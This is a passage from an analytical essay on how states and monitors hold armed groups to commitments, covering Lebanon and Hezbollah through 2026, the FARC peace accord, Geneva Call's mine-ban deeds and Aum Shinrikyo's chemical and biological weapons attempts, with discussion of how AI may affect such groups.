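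A dispute over one building in the village of Yanuh shows how hard it was to check compliance. On 13 December Israel warned that it would bomb the building because it contained Hezbollah military infrastructure. The Lebanese army had already inspected it in coordination with the Mechanism, the monitoring committee that the United States chairs under the 2024 terms. Soldiers searched it again while peacekeepers guarded the outside. They reported no weapons, and Israel suspended the strike. In January Israel said it had killed Hezbollah's liaison officer in the village, and claimed that he had received the army's notification and warned fighters to move the weapons out. If so, the only inspection Israel could get had helped Hezbollah hide its weapons, but Israel may have been rejecting that inspection on the basis of a false claim.

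Israel's foreign ministry called the Lebanese army's work "an encouraging beginning" in January but said Hezbollah was rearming faster than the army was disarming it. The ministry may have been right about the country as a whole, since the army had hardly begun north of the Litani. Lebanon's cabinet took note of the plan for the second phase on 16 February, two weeks before the truce collapsed.

### From renewed war to a stalled agreement

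On 2 March 2026 Hezbollah fired rockets at Israel to avenge Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, whom US-Israeli strikes had killed. Israel responded with heavy bombing and a ground invasion (Hürriyet Daily News, *Lebanon, Israel and US sign trilateral framework pact*, 2026). Lebanon had promised to prevent such attacks by Hezbollah, whose reason for this one had nothing to do with Lebanon.

Israel and Lebanon agreed a ceasefire on 16 April and extended it in May. On 3 June they made it conditional on a complete halt to Hezbollah's fire and the removal of its operatives from the area south of the Litani (Jewish Virtual Library, *Joint Statement*, 2026). Hezbollah, which was not a party to the truce, could therefore end it at any time. On 26 June the two governments signed a broader agreement with the United States (JNS, *Trilateral Framework*, 2026). Under it, the Lebanese army would take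 over small "pilot zones" one at a time. Once it was confirmed that Hezbollah no longer had weapons in a zone, reconstruction would begin and civilians could return, while Israeli forces gradually pulled back.

| | Resolution 1701 (2006) | Truce of November 2024 | Framework of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who agreed | The Security Council adopted it; Israel, Lebanon and Hezbollah accepted it | Israel and Lebanon | Israel, Lebanon and the United States |
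| When Israel withdraws | As the Lebanese army and UNIFIL deploy | Within 60 days | In stages, after verified disarmament |
| Who monitors | UNIFIL | A US-chaired committee with France, Israel, Lebanon and UNIFIL | A military coordination group with US participation |
| Hezbollah's response | Accepted the ceasefire, kept its weapons | Approved the truce, resisted disarmament beyond the south | Rejected it |

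Each successive text made Israel's withdrawal depend more on what happened to Hezbollah, and Hezbollah accepted less of it. Hezbollah rejected the framework outright and warned that enforcing it could lead to civil war, according to Long War Journal's *The Israel-Lebanon framework agreement explained* (2026). Amal, a Shiite party allied with Hezbollah, has since defended the older resolution against the new agreement. Ya Libnan's *Dozens of Hezbollah rockets and launchers struck in southern Lebanon* (2026) reports that Amal rejected reported plans to merge the two and said the priority was to make Israel withdraw.

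Just Security's legal analysis *The Israel-Lebanon Framework Agreement* (2026) is more hopeful. It argues that previous withdrawals left a power vacuum, and that gradual withdrawals, each matched by the arrival of the Lebanese army, are more likely to restore the government's control. The pilot zones have not gone well. The army began to deploy on 21 July, and five days later it accused Israel of preventing its soldiers from taking over villages. In September, Hezbollah attacked Israeli forces with drones during fighting over Ali Taher, a strategic hill. By mid-November nobody had certified any of the first zones as disarmed, and the governments had not agreed on an independent body to do it, according to a Washington Institute assessment summarised in Eurasia Review's opinion article *A Little Headroom In Lebanon*.

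On 30 November Israel was still bombing the south. *Israeli strikes hit southern Lebanon as drones fly over Beirut* (Arab News, 2026) cites Lebanese figures of over 4,300 dead, 12,400 injured and more than a million displaced since 2 March. Resolution 1701 stays in force, but the mandate of UNIFIL, which monitored it, ends on 31 December. From then on, according to *UNIFIL* (Libnanews), its remaining troops can protect UN staff and watch the area around their bases, but can no longer patrol or monitor the ceasefire generally.

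### Unwilling, unable, or afraid of civil war

A host state can fail to stop an armed group because it does not want to or because it cannot. A state that does not want to breaches its duty of due diligence, as Albania did when it gave no warning of the mines. A government that cannot stop the group still meets that duty if it does what it can, such as warning the intended victims, prosecuting people it catches and asking for help.

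The ICJ drew this distinction in a 2005 case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. Uganda complained that its neighbour had tolerated anti-Ugandan rebels in the mountains along their border. The judges noted that the area was remote and that neither government had been able to end the rebel activity there, so they refused to treat the Congolese government's inaction as toleration.

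Lebanon is harder to classify. The army's work in the south suggests that the government was willing to restrain Hezbollah and, in that area, at least partly able to. Hezbollah once had up to 40,000 fighters by one estimate, though the war of 2023–24 greatly reduced that number. The army has made much less headway north of the Litani. But the government has also shown signs of reluctance. In October 2026 security forces stopped a vehicle carrying about 780 kilograms of explosives, which Hezbollah admitted were its own. The justice minister wanted to send the case to a special court, but the cabinet postponed the decision because ministers could not agree. Prosecutors still charged thirteen Hezbollah members on 30 October.

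The main reason for the hesitation seems to be the risk of civil war. Hezbollah has broad support among Lebanese Shiites, who are roughly a third of the population, and the war of 1975–1990 is a living memory. A simple comparison shows why this matters. Let S be the harm that foreign strikes do if the government leaves the group alone, and s the harm they still do if it confronts the group. Let p be the chance that confrontation starts a civil war, and W the harm of that war. Confrontation makes sense for the government only if

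S − s > pW

Suppose, for illustration, that S = 10 and W = 100. If the strikes would stop completely once the government acted (s = 0), the government could accept a risk of civil war of up to 10 per cent. If most of the strikes would continue (s = 8), it could accept only 2 per cent. A threat therefore works on a host state only if compliance brings relief. Between November 2025 and February 2026, Israeli strikes continued while Lebanon's army was disarming the south, which gave the government less reason to take the larger risk in the north.

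Israel can reasonably reply that its strikes weaken Hezbollah and so reduce both p and W. Its foreign ministry argued in January that the strikes advance disarmament, which may be true of those on rocket stores. But the strikes also help Hezbollah argue that only its weapons protect the south. Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, has said that Israeli forces will remain in their positions until Hezbollah is disarmed, Hamas is dismantled and threats from Syria are gone, according to Arab News' *Lebanon caught in crossfire of Hezbollah disarmament and Israeli occupation*. Lebanon's government cannot meet the last two conditions. Mohanad Hage Ali, an analyst at the Carnegie research institute, told Arab News that nobody was offering Lebanon's Shiites a timetable for withdrawal that would give them a way out of Hezbollah's grip.

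Lebanon's failure in 2026 therefore seems due more to inability than to unwillingness, though it was also somewhat reluctant. This probably protects it from a strong due diligence claim. But inability does not excuse Lebanon for breaking its November 2024 promise, which covered any operation by Hezbollah, and it has not protected the country from attack.

### When may the victim use force on the host's territory?

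The UN Charter bans the use of force except in self-defence against an armed attack or when the Security Council authorises it, and a state may also invite foreign troops in. Some governments claim that self-defence extends to an armed group on another state's territory if that state is "unwilling or unable" to deal with the threat. Terranova's *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* (2023) traces versions of the claim through South Africa's action in Zambia in 1980, Israel's against the Palestine Liberation Organization in Lebanon in 1981, Turkey's in Iraq in 1996, and the American raid that killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks, whose work Terranova relies on, finds the doctrine's origin in the law of neutrality, which limits how warring states may use a neutral country's territory.

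The United States, Canada, Australia and Turkey all used the argument in letters to the Security Council in 2014 and 2015 to justify strikes on the Islamic State in Syria. Britain has endorsed it too. Germany and Belgium joined the same campaign on the narrower ground that Syria had lost effective control of the territory the Islamic State held. Syria objected, and so have Mexico and Brazil, which were not targets. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, has insisted that governments must not reinterpret the Charter's article on self-defence. Most states have taken no clear position, and lawyers disagree about whether their silence counts as consent.

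The ICJ has not settled whether large-scale attacks by independent armed groups can ever justify force in self-defence. In the Congo case, it found that Uganda had no right of self-defence because the rebels' attacks were not attributable to the Congolese state, and it declined to decide the broader question.

Supporters of the doctrine point out that people under attack are in the same danger whether the neighbouring state is hostile or merely weak. A government whose towns are under rocket fire will not wait for the neighbouring army to become competent. Opponents reply that the doctrine lets a strong state judge a weak one and then bomb it. They add that it removes the protection that due diligence gives a weak government, which can do everything the law requires and still be attacked.

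Hezbollah's rocket fire on 2 March gave Israel a much stronger claim to self-defence than it had in January, when it was bombing depots that it said Hezbollah was rebuilding. The UN Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack, and many lawyers extend this to an imminent attack, but storing rockets is neither. If rearming alone justified force, a state that had been attacked could keep striking for as long as the group existed.

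### Would AI make states invoke the doctrine more often?

Like Tran, Terranova expects AI to make attacks cheaper for armed groups, and she thinks many governments will lack the means to stop them. The usual tests of a state's ability include whether it has met its due diligence obligations, how it responded to earlier attacks, and whether it has enough resources to deal with the group. The poorest countries would be the first to count as "unable", and powerful states could then violate their sovereignty in the name of self-defence. She mainly proposes dropping the word "unable", so that a victim state could use force without consent only where the host state was unwilling to stop the group. She also recommends regulating AI and investing in defences against it.

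The prediction is most convincing for groups like Hezbollah. If AI helps such a group guide drones or choose targets, its attacks will do more damage and neighbouring states will have more reason to strike. The group will also be harder for its host state to disarm. Lebanon's soldiers can seize rocket launchers, and a monitor can certify that a village has none left, but searching the village cannot show that nobody has kept a copy of a targeting program.

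This argument is less convincing for a small group whose main weapon is a model. Suppose five people in three countries use an open-weight model to attack hospital computers through servers rented in a fourth. The victim first has to find out who they are, and attribution is already difficult for ordinary cyberattacks. If it traces the attack to the servers, bombing them would leave every other copy of the model intact. If it identifies the people, it usually needs the local police to find them, and police who can find them can normally arrest them. The group also has no territory to capture or tunnels to destroy. Most lawyers count a cyber operation as an armed attack only if it kills or injures people or causes serious damage, and many attacks of this kind would not.

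Inability to detect a cell has not usually been enough to invite an attack. Several of the hijackers of 11 September 2001 had lived in Hamburg. Germany had been unable to prevent the plot, but it was trustworthy and cooperative, so the United States worked with the German police. It went to war in Afghanistan, whose Taliban rulers sheltered al-Qaeda's leaders and camps. If AI makes hidden cells harder to detect everywhere, rich states will be "unable" as well, and the word will no longer separate the countries a victim might bomb from those it would work with.

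This leaves a real danger, but a narrower one than Terranova describes. A victim is most likely to use force in countries whose government it distrusts or that have no functioning government, and these countries are mostly poor. Attackers could route an operation through servers in such a country so that the retaliation hits people who had nothing to do with it. Governments may also prefer to break into the servers and disable them remotely. States disagree about when such an intrusion violates sovereignty, but it would often not amount to force, so they might not need the doctrine.

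Removing "unable" altogether would be a heavy demand on a state in Israel's position on 2 March, when a group that the host government could not control was firing rockets at it. Deeks has proposed a less drastic change, in which the victim state would first seek the host's consent, ask it to deal with the threat, give it a reasonable time to act, and honestly assess whether it could. Against an AI-equipped cell, those steps would probably do more good than a strike, because even a poorly funded police force can act on a request that names a server and an account.

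## Agreements that armed groups sign themselves: Colombia and Geneva Call

Hezbollah did not sign the promises that Lebanon made about it in 2024 and 2026, but many other armed groups have signed agreements of their own. Some have made peace with their government, and Colombia's accord with the FARC rebels is a prominent recent example. Others have kept fighting but promised to give up a particular weapon or practice. Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation, has spent 25 years persuading groups to make such promises.

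### What the FARC gave up and what it got

The Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), a Marxist guerrilla army, had fought the Colombian state since 1964. Its leaders began formal talks with the government in 2012, with Cuba and Norway as guarantors. In October 2016 voters narrowly rejected the resulting agreement in a referendum. The two sides revised it and signed it again on 24 November, and Congress approved it within a week.

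The FARC agreed to hand over its weapons and dissolve its army. In return, the government let it become a political party and guaranteed the party ten seats in Congress for two four-year terms, starting in 2018. The government also promised land reform and support for farmers who stopped growing coca, the raw material of cocaine.

The hardest issue was punishment. Fighters received an amnesty for rebellion and related political crimes, but not for war crimes or crimes against humanity. A new court, the Special Jurisdiction for Peace, tries those crimes. Commanders who confess fully and early get five to eight years of restricted liberty outside prison, during which they do work that benefits victims. Those who deny the charges and are convicted can get up to 20 years in prison. In *Kallon*, the Sierra Leone judges had refused to let an amnesty stop them from trying rebels for international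 crimes. The Colombian negotiators avoided that problem by excluding such crimes from their amnesty.

In the repeated game, the seats and lighter sentences raise R, the value of peace. Anyone who returns to war loses the special court's terms and faces the ordinary courts, which lowers P, the value of conflict.

### The legal form

The two sides called the accord a "special agreement" under Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions. That article encourages the parties to a civil war to adopt rules that the Conventions otherwise apply only to wars between states. Day and Katz give two earlier examples. In 1992 the warring parties in Bosnia agreed to follow some of these rules, and in 2004 Sudan and two rebel movements promised that humanitarian aid in Darfur would respect the Conventions.

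Colombia applied the idea of a special agreement much more broadly, since much of its accord is about land, politics and security. Day and Katz infer from this that Colombia thinks special agreements can go beyond the laws of war. Calling the accord a special agreement probably does not make a promise of land reform an international obligation. The Geneva Conventions do not specify which body of law governs special agreements.

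The FARC still had reason to want the accord labelled international. Day and Katz point out that rebels who rely on domestic law have to trust their opponent, because the government enforces the deal, its courts interpret it and its legislature can repeal it. But in Colombia, domestic institutions have probably protected the accord more than the label has. In 2017 Congress amended the constitution to require state bodies to carry out the accord in good faith for three full presidential terms, until 2030. President Iván Duque, a critic of the accord, objected in 2019 to parts of the law governing the special court. The lower house voted against him, and the Constitutional Court ended the attempt.

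### Counting the weapons

The UN Security Council created a mission of unarmed observers in January 2016, during the talks. The observers monitored the ceasefire together with officers from the government and the FARC. Fighters gathered in 26 camps, where the observers registered their weapons and locked them in containers. About 7,000 fighters disarmed, and the UN collected about 9,000 weapons. It also destroyed explosives and ammunition from caches whose locations the FARC had disclosed. More than 13,000 people eventually registered as former members, including unarmed supporters and prisoners.

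For the people who took part, the accord met the four conditions that make a treaty hold. The FARC had consented, the UN could check its conduct, and the government could identify members who broke the deal and punish them by withdrawing benefits. Checking was feasible partly because rifles are physical objects. An observer could compare the number of weapons with the number of fighters, and fighters no longer had the rifles stored in UN containers.

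### The fighters who stayed out

Some FARC units never joined the accord. In mid-2016 the First Front, a unit in the south-eastern jungle, announced that it would not disarm. Its commander, known as Iván Mordisco, later built a much larger organisation. In August 2019 Iván Márquez, who had led the FARC's negotiating team, appeared in a video with other former commanders and declared a return to war, accusing the state of betraying the accord. The special court expelled him, and he lost the lighter sentence he had negotiated.

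In the standard article on spoilers, published in 1997, the political scientist Stephen Stedman divided them by what they want. Limited spoilers have specific grievances, such as a lack of security, which a government can address. Greedy spoilers want more when the costs and risks of fighting are low and less when they are high. Total spoilers want complete power and reject any compromise. Stedman thought concessions to greedy or total spoilers would encourage them to demand more.

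The Colombian dissidents look mostly greedy, and the accord's success may have made holding out more profitable. Suppose 10,000 fighters share the income from cocaine and illegal gold mining equally. If 9,000 of them disarm and the other 1,000 keep only a quarter of the business, each holdout earns two and a half times as much as before. In the repeated game, P rises for the holdouts as more of their comrades make peace. The state could have prevented this by moving quickly into the areas the FARC left, but in many places it did not. Drug-trafficking groups expanded into some of these areas, as did the National Liberation Army (ELN), a guerrilla group that was not part of the accord.

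According to government estimates, the dissidents grew from a few hundred fighters in 2016 to several thousand by 2025, many of them new recruits. President Gustavo Petro, elected in 2022, negotiated with several factions. Mordisco's organisation split over the talks in 2024, and his faction went back to fighting. In January 2025 the ELN attacked a rival dissident faction and people it accused of supporting that faction in Catatumbo, near the Venezuelan border, and more than 50,000 people fled. The dead included former FARC members who had kept their side of the accord. More than 400 former FARC members have been murdered since 2016.

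The accord has nevertheless survived, and most of those who disarmed have not returned to war. In September 2025 the special court issued its first sentences, giving seven former FARC leaders eight years of restricted liberty for a policy of kidnapping. But international and political support was weakening as 2026 began. The party's guaranteed seats were due to end in July 2026. The Security Council had renewed the UN mission only until the end of October 2026 and had ended its monitoring of the court's sentences. The president who took office in August 2026 is the last one covered by the constitutional amendment.

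### How accords fare when some groups stay outside

*Sabotaging the Peace* (2002), by Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter, compared 14 peace agreements signed between 1988 and 1998 to see whether outsiders wreck them. The parties carried out 25 per cent of the agreements that had faced terrorist violence and 60 per cent of those that had not. Kydd and Walter argue that extremists attack to make each side doubt the other. After a bombing, the government cannot tell whether the moderate leaders were unable or unwilling to stop it. The sample is so small that two or three cases could change the result, and violence may be more common where an agreement was already failing.

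Desirée Nilsson's *Partial Peace* (2008) compared agreements after the Cold War that included every rebel group with agreements that left some out. Its findings are more encouraging, because groups that signed were no more likely to return to war when others remained outside. Nilsson argues that signatories already expect violence from the excluded groups and take it into account. Governments might also prefer partial deals when the outsiders are weak, which would make these deals look safer than they are.

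The two results are reasonably consistent. Violence by outsiders is most dangerous to an agreement when the signatories cannot tell who is responsible. In Colombia, the government and the former FARC leadership could usually agree that an attack was the work of dissidents or the ELN, so it did not count as a breach by either signatory. But a country can still be at war even when the signatories keep to their deal. Peace agreements with armed groups are not rare. Escola de Cultura de Pau, a peace research institute in Barcelona, recorded 53 peace processes in 2025 and described them as increasingly fragmented.

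### A pledge for groups that cannot join treaties

An armed group can also accept limits without ending its war. The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines, which a person sets off by stepping on or touching them. Only states can join. It requires them to punish people who use these mines on their territory, but this threat is weak for rebels who already face prison for rebellion. Bongard and Somer (2011) report in *Monitoring armed non-state actor compliance with humanitarian norms* that armed groups used such mines in at least 28 countries between 1999 and 2009, while 21 governments allegedly did. The FARC was among the heaviest users.

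Campaigners for the mine ban founded Geneva Call in 2000 to persuade armed groups to give up mines as well. A group's leaders sign a standard document called a Deed of Commitment, which Geneva Call countersigns and the canton of Geneva keeps. The deed is legally a unilateral declaration, and a group must accept the whole text or not sign.

Geneva Call (2023) publishes the text of the mine deed. Signatories give up the use, development, production, purchase, storage and transfer of anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances", and must destroy any they have. The ban covers any device that a person's presence, proximity or contact sets off, including home-made bombs and anti-vehicle mines that work this way. The group must also:

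- help with mine clearance and assistance to victims;
- let Geneva Call and its partners visit and inspect any area where there may be mines, and give them information;
- issue orders to its fighters, train them and discipline those who disobey;
- accept that Geneva Call may publicise whether it is complying.

Geneva Call has since written deeds on protecting children (2010), sexual violence (2012), health care (2018) and starvation (2021). According to Geneva Call's *What are the Deeds of Commitment?*, a group can sign only if it has a chain of command that can get orders to every level and gives staff direct access to the territory it controls. Groups that do not qualify can still take part in talks and training.

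### How the mine deed compares with the mine treaty

Geneva Call checks compliance through the groups' own reports, information from journalists, charities and governments, and visits to the field. Bongard and Somer, who both worked for Geneva Call, compared this system with that of the Ottawa Convention in early 2012:

| | Mine deed | Ottawa Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Members that had reported on compliance | 38 of 41 | 155 of 156 filed a first report; 54–79% filed yearly updates |
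| Who can order an investigation on site | Geneva Call | A majority of member states |
| On-site investigations of alleged breaches | 3 | 0 |
| Deadline for destroying stocks | None | Four years |
| Main penalty | Geneva Call publicises the breach | Member states can request action and suggest collective measures |

The armed groups accepted closer inspection than most governments do. Geneva Call had visited 29 of the 41 signatories, and none had refused a visit. Seven of the other 12 had dissolved soon after signing, and governments blocked access to the remaining five. When Geneva Call asked six signatories about alleged breaches, all six answered, four of them after an internal investigation.

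Some groups sent Geneva Call detailed reports, but others sent little information and would not give exact numbers for their stocks. Geneva Call often lacked the money or staff to follow up promptly. Its more recent guidance calls for an implementation plan with dates, which partly makes up for the missing deadlines.

Publicity is the only formal penalty, and Geneva Call is reluctant to use it. In the worst cases it could suspend dialogue, report the violations publicly and repudiate the group's Deed of Commitment, but it says it has never done this. Its caution is reasonable, because it would lose access to a group it denounced. Some signatories have proposed that the others condemn or expel a group that violates its commitments.

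### Mines destroyed and pledges broken

By February 2012, the 41 signatories had destroyed more than 20,000 mines from their stocks. They came from ten countries and territories, and 19 were no longer active because they had dissolved, given up fighting or joined a government. An undated Geneva Call page gives a later total of 49 signatories and "several dozen thousand" mines destroyed. In January 2019 the Polisario Front, which seeks independence for Western Sahara, destroyed its last 2,485 mines, according to Geneva Call's history of its work. Fewer groups had enforced the ban among their own members. Geneva Call's *Progress Report 07* counted 21 signatories that had reportedly taken steps such as orders, training or discipline by 2007.

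The Sudan People's Liberation Movement/Army went further than the other armed groups. Geneva Call's *South Sudan* records that it renounced mines in 2001 as a rebel movement and later governed the new state of South Sudan, which joined the Ottawa Convention in 2011. Its leaders had worried about the harm mines were doing to their own people.

Geneva Call found conclusive evidence of a breach in only one case. The Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), a rebel group in the southern Philippines, had used mines that a fighter set off by pulling a string. The MILF argued that the deed allowed these mines because a fighter chose when they exploded. Investigators replied in 2002 that a victim could also trip the string, and the MILF agreed to stop using the mines.

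New allegations followed in 2008. Geneva Call needed more than a year to get investigators to the area, mainly because of the fighting. They travelled there in November 2009 with the consent of both the government and the rebels, and concluded that someone had used banned mines in two incidents and probably in a third. Several armed groups were active nearby, and the team could not prove that the MILF was responsible, though it thought forces linked to the MILF were likely involved in one incident. The MILF agreed to teach its fighters about the ban.

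UN monitors reported in 2006 that Ethiopia had sent 180 anti-personnel mines to Puntland, a self-governing region of Somalia. Ethiopia and Puntland both denied it. In 2007, Puntland's commanders let Geneva Call inspect several arsenals. The team found no banned mines beyond 48 that Puntland had declared in 2004, and a British charity destroyed those the following year. Clearance teams later destroyed another 460 anti-personnel mines in the region. Bongard and Somer acknowledge how hard it is to know whether a group has declared its whole stock. Even so, Geneva Call did inspect Puntland's arsenals, whereas the other members of the Ottawa Convention never sent anyone to investigate Ethiopia, a fellow member.

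This is a good record, but most of the evidence comes from Geneva Call itself, and the groups that sign are probably the ones that need mines least. In 2010–11, campaigners confirmed that armed groups were using mines in four countries, the lowest number since their monitoring began in 1999. Three of those countries (Afghanistan, Colombia and Pakistan) had no signatories. The deed may have changed behaviour elsewhere, or attracted groups already willing to give up mines. The destroyed stocks are stronger evidence, because a destroyed mine cannot injure anyone, whatever the group's motives.

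The wider ban on mines has since weakened. The Nation's *Global Landmine Casualties Reach Four-Year High Amid Conflict Surge* reports that several European states want to leave the Ottawa Convention and that Ukraine has announced its withdrawal. Myanmar, where both the army and armed groups increased their use of mines, had more than 2,000 incidents in the latest annual count, the most of any country.

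### Does signing make the groups respectable?

Many governments object that talking to armed groups rewards violence. A group that gets a ceremony in Geneva through kidnappings and bombings can present itself as a responsible authority, and its rivals may conclude that violence brings attention. Day and Katz report that states often avoid any contact that might give such groups political or moral legitimacy. Some scholars also worry that letting armed groups help make law would lower legal standards.

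The usual reply is that signing the mine deed, like applying Common Article 3, does not change a group's legal status. According to a statement reproduced in the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a deed gives its signatories no political or legal recognition. The casebook presents this statement alongside a 2019 pledge by a Congolese militia to protect health care.

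That answers the legal objection but not the political one, because signing still brings leaders prestige. They sign in the room of Geneva's city hall where governments adopted the first Geneva Convention in 1864. Prestige is part of what they get in exchange for accepting inspections, so if Geneva Call removed it, fewer leaders would go and the organization would lose much of its influence.

The better defence is that the prestige is small and conditional, while the gains for civilians can be large. A deed does not stop a government from fighting the group or prosecuting its members. The Philippine government was at war with the MILF when it let the investigators in, and it signed a final peace agreement with the group in 2014. The mine inspections may not have helped bring about the agreement, but they evidently did not prevent it. Refusing all contact also has a drawback, because a group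 that gets no credit for good behaviour has less reason to behave well. The UN lists armed forces and groups that recruit or kill children, and a group can get off the list only by negotiating a plan with the UN, which requires its government's consent. Bongard and Somer note that without this consent the group seems to stay on the list even if it has stopped these abuses.

The objection is strongest when a group wants a signing ceremony but restricts inspections, or when its main activity is murdering civilians. Geneva Call requires direct access, which gives some protection against the first problem. A government can also make recognition depend on conduct over several years. The United States kept the FARC on its list of terrorist organisations until late 2021, five years after the accord, then removed it and listed the two main dissident organisations instead.

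### Could a deed cover AI weapons?

None of Geneva Call's five deeds covers AI. The mine deed worked as well as it did because mines are physical and leave evidence, the signatories had commanders who could enforce it, and those commanders wanted to look legitimate. All of these advantages are weaker for AI weapons, though to different degrees.

A deed against AI itself would be hopeless, because the same model has too many harmless uses. The mine deed avoids a similar problem by defining mines by their effect, as weapons that the victim sets off. A deed on AI could ban weapons that select and attack people without a human decision, or any use of AI to attack hospitals. Disputes like the one over string-pulled mines would still arise. A drone might require its operator to approve each target but keep attacking without approval if it lost its radio link. The group could say that a human was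 in control, and an investigator could reply that the drone was able to attack without one.

Collecting evidence would be harder too. The team in Mindanao could not prove who had laid the mines there, even though mines leave fragments, craters and often witnesses. A crashed drone leaves wreckage, but inspectors may not be able to tell whether a person approved its last target if the crash destroyed the data or the group withheld it. If a group breaks into a hospital's computers from a rented server abroad, inspectors visiting its territory may find no evidence there. They also could not verify disarmament, because a group could delete a model in front of witnesses and keep a copy.

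The copying problem would also make splinter groups more dangerous. When Mordisco's unit refused to disarm, it kept its own rifles but not the 9,000 weapons in the UN containers. If a rebel army gave up a targeting program, any programmer who joined the dissidents could bring a complete copy. A deed binds only a group's leaders and those who obey them, so a few defectors with a copy could regain most of what the group had given up.

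Many armed groups could meet Geneva Call's organisational requirements. The ICRC (2025) counted 92 groups that fully control territory and 138 that contest it, together about 62 per cent of the groups in its survey. Most of these 230 groups had held or contested their territory for at least four years. They have commanders, and inspectors would know where to find them. But a ten-person ransomware gang has no territory to inspect, and its members may know each other only by online names.

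The wish for legitimacy may be the hardest advantage to reproduce for AI weapons. By the time Geneva Call began, most governments had agreed to ban mines, so a rebel group could claim to meet the same standard as a respectable state. Mines also kill the group's own supporters, often years after the fighting, and the deed describes their military value as limited. There is no comparable treaty on AI weapons, armies are adopting them quickly, and their victims are usually on the other side. A commander could reasonably ask why rebels should give up a weapon that the government is using against them.

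Geneva Call could still make progress with rules on how groups use AI, without trying to stop them from having it. Its *Preserving Humanity on All Fronts* (2026) reports that in 2025 the organisation was in contact with 186 armed groups and authorities, obtained 15 new written commitments and carried out nine full reviews of existing ones. Geneva Call also worked with the command of Ukraine's drone forces to write practical guidance on following the laws of war in drone operations, which reached an estimated 8,950 people. That guidance was for a state's army, but Geneva Call could give similar instructions to armed groups that fly drones, as some in Colombia do. It could also extend its health care deed to cover attacks on hospital computers. Groups that already protect clinics might accept this because they would give up little, though proving a breach would still be difficult.

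Armed groups' access to weapons and technology matters as much as their promises. Human Rights Watch's *Landmine Stockpiles and Their Destruction* (2019) found that fewer armed groups could get factory-made mines because production and trade had largely stopped under the Ottawa Convention. Governments cut this supply without needing the groups' agreement. Most groups that still used mines made their own from local materials, but a group that can download a capable open-weight AI model does not need to build one.

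## Aum Shinrikyo: a chemical weapons ban and a group that ignored it

Governments have tried to restrict poison gas, as they have mines. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, bans chemical weapons and requires each member state to make them a crime for everyone under its authority. Japan signed on the first day. Less than eighteen months later, a Japanese religious movement, Aum Shinrikyo, was killing people with the nerve agent sarin. The Convention came into force only in April 1997, so it was not a legal obstacle to the movement, and Aum's leaders would probably have ignored it if it had been.

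### A religious movement with a weapons programme

Aum began in the mid-1980s as a Tokyo yoga studio run by Chizuo Matsumoto, an acupuncturist who renamed himself Shoko Asahara. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and about two dozen properties in Japan, as well as offices in the United States, Germany and Russia, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Its money came from donations, course fees and businesses, including a computer shop. One of its leaders put its net worth at about $1.5 billion. That may be an exaggeration, but Aum could afford to spend millions of dollars on weapons.

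Aum's first killings were in 1989, when members murdered a follower who wanted to leave and, later that year, a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. In 1990 Asahara and other members ran for parliament and won almost no votes. Bleek sees this humiliation as the point when Aum stopped preparing to survive the apocalypse and decided to start it.

Two Aum members, Masami Tsuchiya and Seiichi Endo, secretly made sarin in 1993, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*. On 27 June 1994 a team released it from a truck in the city of Matsumoto, next to a dormitory that housed three judges hearing a property case Aum expected to lose. The gas killed seven people and sent about 500 to hospital. On 20 March 1995 members left bags of sarin on five Tokyo subway trains and punctured them. Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk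 of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, counts thirteen dead and more than 5,500 injured. Other counts put the injured nearer 3,800, about 1,000 of whom needed to be hospitalized.

Aum attacked the subway even though it had land, businesses and thousands of members to lose, which should have made it easy to deter in a repeated game. It lost most of them after the attack. Police arrested more than 200 people, and in 2018 Japan hanged Asahara and twelve others. But Asahara had taught his followers that the world was about to end, so he cared little about the future he stood to lose. Aum had also got away with its earlier crimes, which Bleek thinks emboldened it. After the Matsumoto attack, police at first suspected a local resident whose wife was in a coma from the gas. By March 1995 Aum's leaders expected a police raid within days, so they had little left to protect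 by holding back.

### Why the sarin worked and the biology did not

Aum tried biological weapons first. In 1990 members drove trucks around Tokyo and two American naval bases, spraying what they believed was botulinum toxin. Using accounts from insiders, some of them in prison, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues estimated in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012) that the group had made about 450 tonnes of the liquid. It seems to have harmed nobody, not even a member who fell into a tank of it. In 1992 members travelled to Central Africa hoping to bring back the Ebola virus. In 1993 they sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of a building in a residential area. Neighbours complained about the smell. Police took samples but didn't test them until after the subway attack, nearly two years later.

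Bleek thinks Aum most likely failed because it never had a dangerous strain of either organism. Its anthrax was a type used in vaccines. He also thinks that even with a dangerous strain, Aum would still have struggled to grow it, avoid infecting its own members, and spread it effectively.

Lack of skill was part of the problem. Endo, who ran the biological programme, had studied veterinary medicine and then virology, but he had little practical experience with bacteria. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said when presenting his findings, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Danzig thought chemistry was more forgiving, because someone with proper training, which Tsuchiya had, can follow a recipe.

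Even Aum's chemists had trouble producing sarin at scale. The group built a plant meant to make thousands of kilograms a year, but had to close it after an accident in 1994, and failed to recruit Russian weapons engineers who might have saved the project. The sarin used in the subway was a small, impure batch that members made hurriedly. A working plant could have supplied far deadlier attacks.

Secrecy hampered Aum's weapons work. Laboratories could legitimately buy bacteria from culture collections, but Aum avoided this, presumably because investigators could have traced an order after an attack. Members instead dug up soil, tried to steal a strain from a laboratory, and finally got one from a sympathiser. They also could not ask outside experts what they were doing wrong. When police arrested three leaders over a land fraud in 1990, Aum thought a raid would follow and dismantled its weapons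 facilities, although the police knew nothing about them.

Difficulties of this kind compound. Suppose an attack takes five steps and a group has a one-in-five chance of managing each. Its chance of managing all five is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 per cent. Advice that doubles its chance at one step only doubles the total, to about 0.06 per cent, but advice that doubles its chance at every step raises the total 32-fold, to about 1 per cent. The figures are invented, and real steps are not independent, but they show why modest help throughout an attack could matter more than excellent help with one part of it. By the same arithmetic, a control that stops nine in ten attempts at a single step removes nine-tenths of the total risk, however good the attackers are at the other four.

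### How the Convention reaches individuals

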